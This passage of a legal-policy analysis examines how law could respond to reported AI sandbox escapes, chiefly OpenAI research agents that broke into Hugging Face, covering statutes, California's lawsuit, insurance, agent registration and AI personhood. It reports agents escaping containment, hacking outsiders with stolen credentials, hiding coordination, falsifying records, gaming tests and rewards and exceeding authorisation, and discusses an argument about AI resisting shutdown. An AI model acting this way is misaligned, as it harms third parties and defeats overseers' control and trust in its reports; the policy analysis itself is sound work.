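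Legislators chose the high threshold in SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but the work unfinished. There is a reasonable case for some threshold, because models often probe their test environments and an office that received a report of every attempt might miss the serious ones. But the law could require a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's computer without permission. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and all three of Anthropic's cases, but not every failed attempt to leave a sandbox.

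The legislature arranged a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer, but not of the definition of an incident. OpenAI has since voluntarily gone further than the law requires. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The company can withdraw that promise, whereas breaking SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

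### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York nearly had a law that would have covered the break-in. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Lawmakers then amended the act to follow California's definitions closely. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to unreleased models because it also uses a computing threshold, and it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Even if it had been in force in July, that deadline would not have applied to the break-in, which falls outside the amended definition.

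The same points determine how much Illinois's SB 315 could add in a case like this one. The bill would not cover the research model if its duties start only at release, or the break-in if an incident requires injury or enormous damage.

The EU's AI Act defines incidents more broadly than California's law but covers less of what happens inside a laboratory. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and the hardware they run on, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

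But the act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. A laboratory that tested a model it never meant to sell would have a strong argument that the act did not apply. The Hugging Face case is more complicated because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, also took part. If OpenAI was offering that model in the EU, it already had duties to assess and reduce the model's risks.

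A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds some detail, giving a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Under it, OpenAI might have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack but not the research model's, although the research model carried out most of the attack. European lawmakers could fix this by starting the reporting duty during training.

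### *People v. OpenAI*

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, two older and broader laws that do not require a critical safety incident. Mint called it the first state lawsuit specifically about the cyberattacks.

Attorneys general from other states had already told OpenAI in an August letter that it might have broken consumer protection and data-privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* put the group at 15 states and said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI had not released the model in the sense that matters for product liability, but Bonta's claims do not depend on whether it did.

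The **unfair competition law** forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, while it broke its own policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state only has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The attorney general also does not have to show a loss of his own. The nonprofit LASST does, which is the weak point in its lawsuit under the same law.

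According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state also objects to the unauthorised access itself. If it argues that the access was unlawful under California's hacking statute, it will have to prove that OpenAI knew. The claim about misleading statements looks stronger, because it depends on whether the company described its safeguards accurately.

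**Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or a usable road. A pig farm that makes one neighbour's garden unbearable is a private nuisance, and it becomes a public one if it makes the whole town stink. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the lawsuit mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

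Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid order against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's case is closer to traditional nuisance than either of these, because OpenAI was running the tests itself and could stop them.

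The state will find it hardest to show that enough people are affected. The known attacks reached a limited number of organisations, and most internet users noticed nothing. A judge might accept that a serious threat to the public is enough, but would want evidence that the threat continues. OpenAI can say that it has already changed its practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the company's promises of stronger controls, "more isolated" test environments and faster intervention.

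### More than 80 losses of control

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. As IBTimes UK points out, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A loss of control could be anything from an agent reaching a forbidden machine inside OpenAI for ten seconds to one spending two days in a third party's servers.

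Even so, the number matters for foreseeability, especially if many of the 80 came before July. It also shows how little SB 53's reporting rules may reveal. If none of the 80 hurt anyone or involved the kind of deception the law covers, SB 53 did not require anyone to report them, and the state learned the number only by investigating.

The state says it still does not know the details. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A facility regulator could normally inspect the records without waiting for a lawsuit.

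### What the state wants and what OpenAI replies

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up the related profits and pay civil penalties. The complaint does not seek compensation for Hugging Face, although NPR refers to "monetary damages".

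The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the judge counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation, because the company had sent so many misleading communications. Having to give up profits could also be expensive, though it is hard to say what profit OpenAI made from testing a model it never sold.

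The order about testing would matter most. It could in effect let a judge write safety rules for one laboratory, such as how isolated its sandboxes must be and when staff must stop a run. Courts have some experience of supervising prisons and polluted land this way, but they have no staff of AI engineers, and the order would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told AP that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. A factory may not pollute a river just because the factory upstream does, so the fact that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence for OpenAI and a better argument for a law that covers them all.

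Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta defended the lawsuit in his newsletter the following Sunday, 22 November. Both claims were still allegations at that point, and no court had ruled on either.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But penalties do not compensate victims, and a smaller company might have no money left for victims. The Price-Anderson Act has addressed a similar problem in the American nuclear industry since 1957.

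Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance for its site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With more than 90 reactors, the total comes to over $15 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. In return, operators can lose many of their usual defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid out about $71 million, including living expenses for families who had left the area.

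Cristian Trout proposed in a 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, that AI developers should have strict but limited liability for the worst accidents, backed by compulsory insurance. Such insurance would improve the incentives of the developer described earlier, which skipped a $1 million precaution because it had only $80 million to pay for a possible $300 million loss. If it had to insure the full $300 million, a fair premium would be $6 million a year without the precaution and $3 million with it. Even with the precaution, the total cost would be $4 million. The tests were worth only $3 million, so the developer would cancel them, as would a company that could pay for the whole loss.

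This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it charged every developer $3 million, none would have a financial reason to spend another $1 million on safety. Nuclear insurers inspect the plants they cover, and AI insurers would have to do the same. They would also have to set premiums with very little experience of losses, and before July many of them would probably have charged far too little for a test like OpenAI's.

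Sharing the cost of an accident across the industry is harder in AI because there are few leading laboratories. If six of them each had to contribute $2 billion after an accident, the pool would hold $12 billion, which would be plenty to compensate a hacked company but far too little for a $200 billion catastrophe. The laboratories might also suffer similar accidents at the same time, since they train their models in similar ways. However, sharing the cost would give each laboratory a good reason to monitor the others' safety.

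The cap on liability is the least attractive part of the nuclear model. Congress accepted it because companies would not build reactors without it, whereas AI companies are already building frontier models. A legislature could require the insurance and the shared pool without capping developers' liability.

### The model as a service that others depend on

The facility rules deal with harm a laboratory does to outsiders, while critical-infrastructure rules deal mostly with disruption to a service that other people need. If a hospital uses an AI model to sort urgent referrals, an outage could delay treatment for thousands of patients even though the model stayed within its limits.

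Treating a widely used model as critical infrastructure would add duties to secure it, keep backups, test recovery plans and report serious disruptions. The EU already has such rules for some digital services, including cloud computing, whose providers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Some of these duties would be relevant to an escape. For example, when OpenAI's agents took over one of its research clusters in July, a rule about attacks on a provider's systems could have required a report, even though the agents were the company's own. But if the rule covered only the service that customers used, it might not apply to a research cluster.

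Utility regulation goes further. An electricity company usually has to serve everyone in its area on fair terms and cannot simply abandon its customers. A similar duty would protect a business that had built its operations around one AI model, but it could work against containment. If a developer discovers that the model sorting a hospital's referrals has started breaking into other systems, the developer should be able to withdraw the model immediately. A duty of continuous service would give the developer a reason to hesitate. The better rule would require the hospital and the developer to have a fallback ready, which would also make any official power to order a shutdown easier to use.

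None of this would have done much about OpenAI's research model, because no customer depended on it. Hugging Face and RubyGems were closer to infrastructure than the attacker was, because many developers build on what they host. Stronger security duties on such services might stop some escaped agents, but they would also make the services pay for protection against other companies' experiments, which Bonta objects to.

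OpenAI prefers to emphasise society-wide defences. The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI safety to the improvements in roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for widespread use. The comparison is fair for released models, but traffic laws also depend on identifying the car, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it.

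### Registering and identifying agents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed registering both AI models and AI agents. In 2023 she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. Developers would tell the government about a model's training and known abilities, and nobody could lawfully run an unregistered model. She has since argued for registering and identifying agents, so that people know who is responsible for an agent before they deal with it.

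AI agents could be registered much as companies are. Before selling to a new company on credit, a supplier can check that the company exists and find out where to send a legal claim. An agent's registration could likewise link it to a person or business that answers for it. A hotel's booking system could turn away agents without a valid registration, and a registrar could suspend the registration of an agent that had caused trouble. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan, Hadfield and colleagues, describes related tools for tracing an agent's actions to its user, certifying what it can do and reversing the harm it has done. Under some proposals, an agent would also hold assets from which to pay damages.

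Registration works best for an agent that has a reason to cooperate. A shopping agent needs the shop to accept it, so it will show its registration if the shop requires it. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, with its registry of companies that provide consumer agents, is designed for this kind of transaction.

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without asking to be accepted, using a malicious dataset and stolen credentials. A rule against accepting unregistered agents would have stopped them only if it also stopped people posing as legitimate users. OpenAI would also have had no reason to register the agents for outside dealings, because it meant to keep them in a sandbox. Registration also doesn't prevent an agent from breaking into a computer.

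A registry of models would have come closer, since it could have covered the research model before any release. The government might then have known that OpenAI had a model with strong hacking abilities, but not that the sandbox had a way out, that agents were using an internal service as a message board, or that on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue. Finding those things out takes inspection and monitoring inside the laboratory.

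A label on all traffic leaving OpenAI's network could still have saved time after the break-in, because Hugging Face could have called the company as soon as it found the intruder. The label would have to come from equipment the agents could not control, because agents trying to hide their cheating might well remove it. Even then, the label could disappear when the agents sent traffic through another company's servers, as they did on their way to Hugging Face.

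The Medicare incident would have been easier to prevent or trace with labelled agents, because that agent was doing ordinary research. The Australian portal could have refused labelled agents that went beyond its public pages, or at least recorded which company had sent this one. If someone was reading the portal's logs, the agency might then have learned of the intrusion from them in June instead of from an OpenAI email in September.

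## The system as a bearer of legal duties or a legal person

No AI system is a defendant in the lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in. California's complaint names two OpenAI organisations and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later, IBTimes UK reports. The research model could not be a defendant because American law treats an AI system as property. Several proposals would at least partly change this by having the law recognise the system itself as an actor, a debtor or a holder of rights.

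### Splitting up legal personhood

Legal personhood is a bundle of powers, rights and duties, and different legal persons have different parts of it. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a supplier, but it can't vote or marry. A two-year-old can inherit a house but owes almost no legal duties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who applied this idea to AI in 1992 and wrote that the bundle "varies with the nature of the entity". A legislature could give an AI system duties towards other people without letting it own anything, or let it own money without protecting the system from deletion.

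*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) sketches one possible bundle of rights and duties for an agent that pursues goals on its own. This "Chartered Autonomous Entity" could own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, maintain itself and avoid harming the wider system.

AI agents might also go to court themselves. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines an agent that buys market data for a start-up and sues when the seller fails to deliver. At present the start-up would have to sue. Letting agents sue would not help Hugging Face, which needs someone to sue who owed it a duty and can pay.

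### Operational agency

The most cautious proposal, Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency", gives the system no legal rights or duties. A court would treat the system as if it had purposes of its own, but only as evidence about the people behind it. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the system to human choices.

The proposed Operational Agency Graph maps causes in cases with many participants. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy copyrighted material on a huge scale. The user's request was lawful, and nobody can sue the agents. A court could use the graph to divide the blame among the user, the developer, the deployer and any company that had adapted the model.

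For Hugging Face, the graph would run from the stolen data back through the agents and their message board to decisions by OpenAI's staff, such as resuming the cyber tests in early July. That would make a negligence claim easier to present, but the defendant would still be OpenAI, and Hugging Face would still have to prove that it was negligent. The graph would be more useful to a victim of Anthropic's tests, because a court might have to divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular.

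The break-in left plenty of the evidence this method needs, but OpenAI, the company under suspicion, held it, and some agents had falsified their records. OpenAI could also use the graph in its own defence, because the more steps the agents took on one another's instructions, the further the harm appears from any human decision.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents directly. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it. A legal actor does not need rights, so it does not have to be a legal person. They admit that the main historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

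They compare an AI agent to a knife. When someone is stabbed, we blame the attacker rather than the knife. But if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, we could reasonably require the knife to do so.

Many legal duties depend on intention, which critics say a machine cannot have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, which a computer system can have whether or not it has feelings. The agents' plan to get into Hugging Face would easily count as an intention under this definition.

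The second half of the proposal would require developers to design agents that obey the law even when their principals order them to break it. This requirement is aimed mainly at high-stakes uses such as government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits and a civil servant's refusal to obey may be the last safeguard. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, May 2026) more cautiously describes law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" technology.

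A legal duty on the agents could have helped Hugging Face, because employer liability requires a wrong by the employee. If the agents had owed a duty not to enter computers without permission, hundreds of them would have broken it. If a legislature also made companies liable for their agents' wrongs, Hugging Face could recover from OpenAI without proving that anyone there was careless. Without that second rule, Hugging Face could not collect any money even if it proved a wrong, because the agents own nothing.

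The design duty would not have prevented OpenAI from measuring its models' hacking ability. Attacking a practice target with the owner's permission is lawful, so a law-following agent could do that and still refuse to attack Hugging Face. But the agent would have to distinguish permitted hacking from forbidden hacking, which is harder than refusing to hack at all.

The agents in the break-in could do some of the reasoning that the proposal requires, since they generally recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. Hundreds of them attacked it anyway, so a legal duty resembling OpenAI's instruction might have had no more effect than the instruction did.

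In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. OpenAI's agents treated the rule about the named flaw similarly, as a risk of disqualification. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that developers might instead design systems to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. Such a system would be much better than an agent that obeys only when it expects someone to check, but its developer would have to show that the acceptance was genuine.

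*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that engineers cannot build legality into a model trained by deep learning the way they write a rule into ordinary software. This is only partly fair, because O'Keefe and colleagues rely on models' growing ability to read and reason about laws in ordinary language and do not propose translating laws into code. But the objection is right about reliability, since a model can state a rule correctly and still break it.

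A developer can at least measure how often that happens. A 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers should consider. OpenAI could have given its models tasks with a tempting but illegal shortcut and counted how often they took it, before running them anywhere with a connection to the outside world.

### Hadfield and Koh's two models

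Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh discuss two ways of making AI agents accountable in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). The law could require an identified human or company to answer for what each agent does. Or it could make the agent a legal person that others can sue in its own name, provided it has assets to pay a judgment.

A **responsible human or company** would have given Hugging Face an obvious defendant, but what Hugging Face had to prove would depend on what "responsible" meant. If OpenAI had to pay for any damage its agents caused, Hugging Face would only have to prove that the agents were OpenAI's and what damage they caused. If OpenAI only had to put its name in a register, Hugging Face would still have to prove fault.

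Containment failures are a good argument for this approach, because it settles who is responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. The approach is harder to apply when agents create other agents, or when one organisation trains the model and another runs it, as in the British incident.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Law at the Speed of AI*, with each AI system registered as a "legal object" tied to one or more legal persons. They warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That is a real drawback for agents that book hotel rooms, but some discouragement would be welcome for hacking tests with a route to the internet.

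Under the **agent with assets** model, a court would first have to decide what the legal person is. If each of the 700 agents that joined the attack were a separate person with $1,000, together they would hold $700,000. If the break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million, the company would have to win against every agent to recover 14% of its loss. A developer could give each agent more money, but OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work, and $1 million for each would total tens of billions of dollars.

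The law could instead treat the model as one legal person with one fund. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also a public product, so a debt from a hacking test might use up the money meant for customers it harmed elsewhere. A court would also have to decide whether a copy of the model inherits the original's debts, since Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. If copies didn't inherit debts, an indebted agent could escape them by moving to a new server.

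An agent that works for customers might earn its own assets, but one in an internal test earns nothing, so OpenAI would have to supply any money the agent paid out. It would be simpler to make OpenAI pay directly.

### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with limited liability for manufacturers, owners and others who paid into the fund.

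The resolution had no legal force. Its description of a smart robot included at least some physical support, so OpenAI's agents would probably not have qualified. If the Commission had proposed a law that also covered software, Hugging Face could have sued the research model and collected from its insurer or the fund.

The insurance and the fund would have provided all of that benefit, and neither requires the model to be a legal person. Motor insurers pay for the damage that cars do, although nobody can sue a car. The limited liability, however, could have left Hugging Face worse off than an ordinary claim against OpenAI would have.

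The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. Once OpenAI came forward about the July break-in, nobody needed to create a new legal person to find someone responsible. This was true even though the break-in may look like the case the 2017 resolution was meant to address, because the system did something that nobody at the company had ordered.

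### Salib and Goldstein's case for limited rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would give AI systems the most rights. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals their makers did not want. The owner of such a system has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has good reason to resist because either would prevent it from reaching its goals.

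They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or hold off. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | AI attacks | AI holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold off** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it holds off, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

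Threatening the AI with punishment does not help much, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down is not very credible because humans could break it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy the system.

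In Salib and Goldstein's example, each honoured contract is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 contracts each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking at the start. Peaceful trade is then the better choice for each side unless it expects the other to attack, in which case it still does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein hope many small contracts would build the necessary trust.

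The sum treats a contract in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. They say that allowing for impatience would generally just require more contracts, but that is true only if the impatience is very slight. If each contract is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300, far below 5,000. With these payoffs, the total can exceed 5,000 only if the loss of value is less than 0.06% per contract. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on both sides caring about contracts far in the future.

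OpenAI's agents had no such future, because each was trying to pass a test in a run that would soon end. They were also seeking private records that Hugging Face would hardly have sold to help someone cheat. Rights would have helped Hugging Face only if the agents had saved enough money to pay damages or to be deterred by the risk of losing it.

The break-in supports Salib and Goldstein's point about punishment, since some agents were willing to sacrifice their own runs. If an agent owned property it wanted to keep, a court could fine it in proportion to the breach. But the agents were cheating for a score, not fighting for survival or seeking computing power for a private goal. Better training and checks could discourage such cheating without giving agents property.

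Property could also make an escape worse, because an agent with money could rent servers or buy stolen passwords. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights may make AI systems more powerful. They would attach duties to those rights, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight and reporting how they use computing power. They also think rights make little difference for systems too weak to threaten humanity, or for systems so powerful that they have nothing to gain from trade. OpenAI's agents did serious damage to one company, but they were probably still too weak to threaten humanity, so even on this theory there was little reason to give them rights in July.

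### The $1 million entity

Joanna Bryson, who argues that people should build robots as tools, wrote a 2017 article against AI personhood with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. According to Ning and Ding, the three object that personhood could allow "responsibility laundering", in which people use an autonomous system to shield themselves from liability.

Suppose a developer sets up an AI system as a legal person, gives it $1 million and has it run a risky test. The system causes $50 million of harm. If the system alone is liable, its victims recover $1 million and bear the other $49 million. The developer keeps whatever it learned and loses only $1 million, so it has little reason to spend $3 million on a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

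The International Tin Council, an organisation that governments set up, traded tin to support the price. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Four years later the House of Lords ruled that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member states, because the council was a legal person in its own right.

A developer can already limit its liability by running a risky project through a subsidiary with little money. Legal personhood for the system would give the developer a further advantage in a negligence case. If the 700 agents were legal persons, OpenAI could argue that their deliberate acts, rather than its own carelessness, had caused the harm.

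Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes an August post in which OpenAI wrote that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". These agents are currently a company's property, but if they were legal persons, the company could begin a defence by arguing that they acted on their own. California's ban on the autonomy defence might still block that argument, but a legislature that created AI persons would need to make that clear.

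Supporters of personhood have three main replies:

- **Minimum capital.** The law could require the entity to hold enough money for the harm it might do. In the example that means $50 million instead of $1 million. Setting the figure is difficult, and a figure that is too low can protect the owner. In 1966 New York's highest court considered a taxi business split among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. A pedestrian whom one of the cabs had badly injured could not reach the owner's own money merely because the company had so little. The court said that any increase in the minimum was up to the legislature.

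- **Insurance.** If the chance of the $50 million accident is 2% a year, a fair premium is $1 million a year, which the entity could pay exactly once. Insurance also works badly with personhood in one respect. Liability policies often exclude harm that the insured person causes deliberately, and the agents entered Hugging Face on purpose. The law would have to require insurers to pay the victim anyway.

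- **Disregarding the entity.** Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts when they have misused it. In 1961 the California Supreme Court said that people who had run a public swimming pool through a company with no substantial assets could be personally liable after a girl drowned there. But courts do this case by case, and a victim might spend years in litigation before finding out.

A simpler answer is to keep the developer fully liable alongside the system. The developer then couldn't use the system's legal personhood to avoid liability. But there would also be little reason left to make the system a person, because an injured party such as Hugging Face would sue OpenAI rather than the agents.

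Courts do not need to make an agent a legal person to take its cryptocurrency, even if the agent has escaped completely and is running on stolen servers. They already hear cases against ships and seized cash, where the real dispute is over which people have a claim to the property.

### Idaho and Utah

Idaho passed a law in 2022 saying that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah passed a similar one in 2024, according to Mukherjee and Chang. Neither law affects a lawsuit in California, but within their own states they rule out electronic persons, Hadfield and Koh's agent with assets, and Salib and Goldstein's package of rights. They would still allow operational agency and a responsible human behind each agent, because neither proposal makes the system a person.

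Law-following AI is harder to classify because scholars disagree about whether bearing duties makes an AI system a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues say that an AI agent can owe duties without being a person, but Mukherjee and Chang define personhood as the capacity to hold rights or bear duties. A judge who adopted the second definition might decide that Idaho's ban on AI personhood prevents AI systems from bearing duties as well as holding rights.

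Ning and Ding criticise these bans as reactive and want graduated categories instead. But even they would reserve a limited form of personhood for systems deeply involved in human life, which OpenAI's agents were not. The break-in mostly supports the bans, since they keep liability with the organisations that could have prevented it. But the bans do not make those organisations pay, so a hacked company in Salt Lake City would still need a claim in negligence or under some other rule.

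A ban may also be easier to get around than it looks. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that existing American law would let someone set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this. If he is right, the software would control a legal person without being one, and that company could hold $1 million and cause $50 million of harm, just as an electronic person could.

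## How a system's classification should change after a failure

One escape should rarely change an AI system's legal category, but it should usually change what its operator may do with it. A dog that bites a postman stays in the same legal category, and its owner is still the person to sue, but the owner may now have to muzzle it. Liability for an AI system mostly depends on who built it, who ran it and whether anyone bought it, and the Hugging Face break-in changed none of those facts about OpenAI's agents. It did show that OpenAI's precautions were too weak for these models.

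A system's classification should change when the facts behind it change. For example, a model that copied itself to stolen servers would no longer be running in its developer's facility. Under a rule based on what the owner knew, like the one for dogs, a developer that had seen its model attack outsiders would also face stricter treatment the next time.

### The response that goes with each classification

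Manufacturers recall or repair dangerous products. For example, a carmaker recalls every car with a faulty brake, including those that never crashed, because they share a design. The case for recalling every copy of an AI model seems even stronger, because the copies are identical. But a model behaves differently with different tools and safeguards, and most copies may be doing harmless work.

After a failure, an employer retrains a **subordinate**, narrows her authority or dismisses her. A firm that dismisses an accountant for falsifying a receipt keeps her colleagues. But shutting down one copy of a model achieves nothing if the operator can start an identical one, so retraining has to change the model all the copies share.

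The keeper of a dangerous animal confines it, and a court can sometimes order the animal destroyed. Deleting a model would stop its owner from running it again, but would also destroy evidence that investigators need.

After an escape, a regulator can suspend the facility's permission to operate, much as a chemical plant that leaks stops production while inspectors check the valves. Suspension also protects outsiders from the next model tested there. But it doesn't correct a harmful tendency in the escaped model, and the developer could move that model to another site.

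### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI acted mostly like the operator of a facility, except that it suspended its own permission. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, immediately after the break-in the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

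The company also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In June, on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue. Under the company's new rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

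Astra, the model that OpenAI restricted most, had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous abilities. The policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said that the company had told the administration voluntarily.

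OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI's own post of the same day names the break-in as one of two developments behind the changes. It matters whether safeguards respond to an incident or to a model's ability, because a policy based on ability can require a pause when nothing has escaped and require nothing after a less capable model escapes. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not placed it at the critical level.

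OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company decided that Astra met the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had written the standard, run the main tests and judged the result.

OpenAI later cancelled the October release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. A careful manufacturer holds back a product that fails a test, but this test is closer to what an employer expects of staff, who should stay within their authority and report honestly. Jain did not say how often a model could exceed its authority and still pass.

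### Anthropic's halted tests and training

After its own incidents, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out the conditions under which outside tests resumed. Testers should normally use a sandbox with no internet access, verify it before every evaluation and first let the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

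Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are sets of practice tasks with automatic rewards, and a badly designed one can reward cheating. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review.

The company had already tried something like retraining. In February it noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier saved version. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

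An Anthropic experiment supports this approach. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the British and Hugging Face incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less. Retraining can therefore address a cause of escapes that a stronger sandbox does not. It is harder to know when retraining has worked. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

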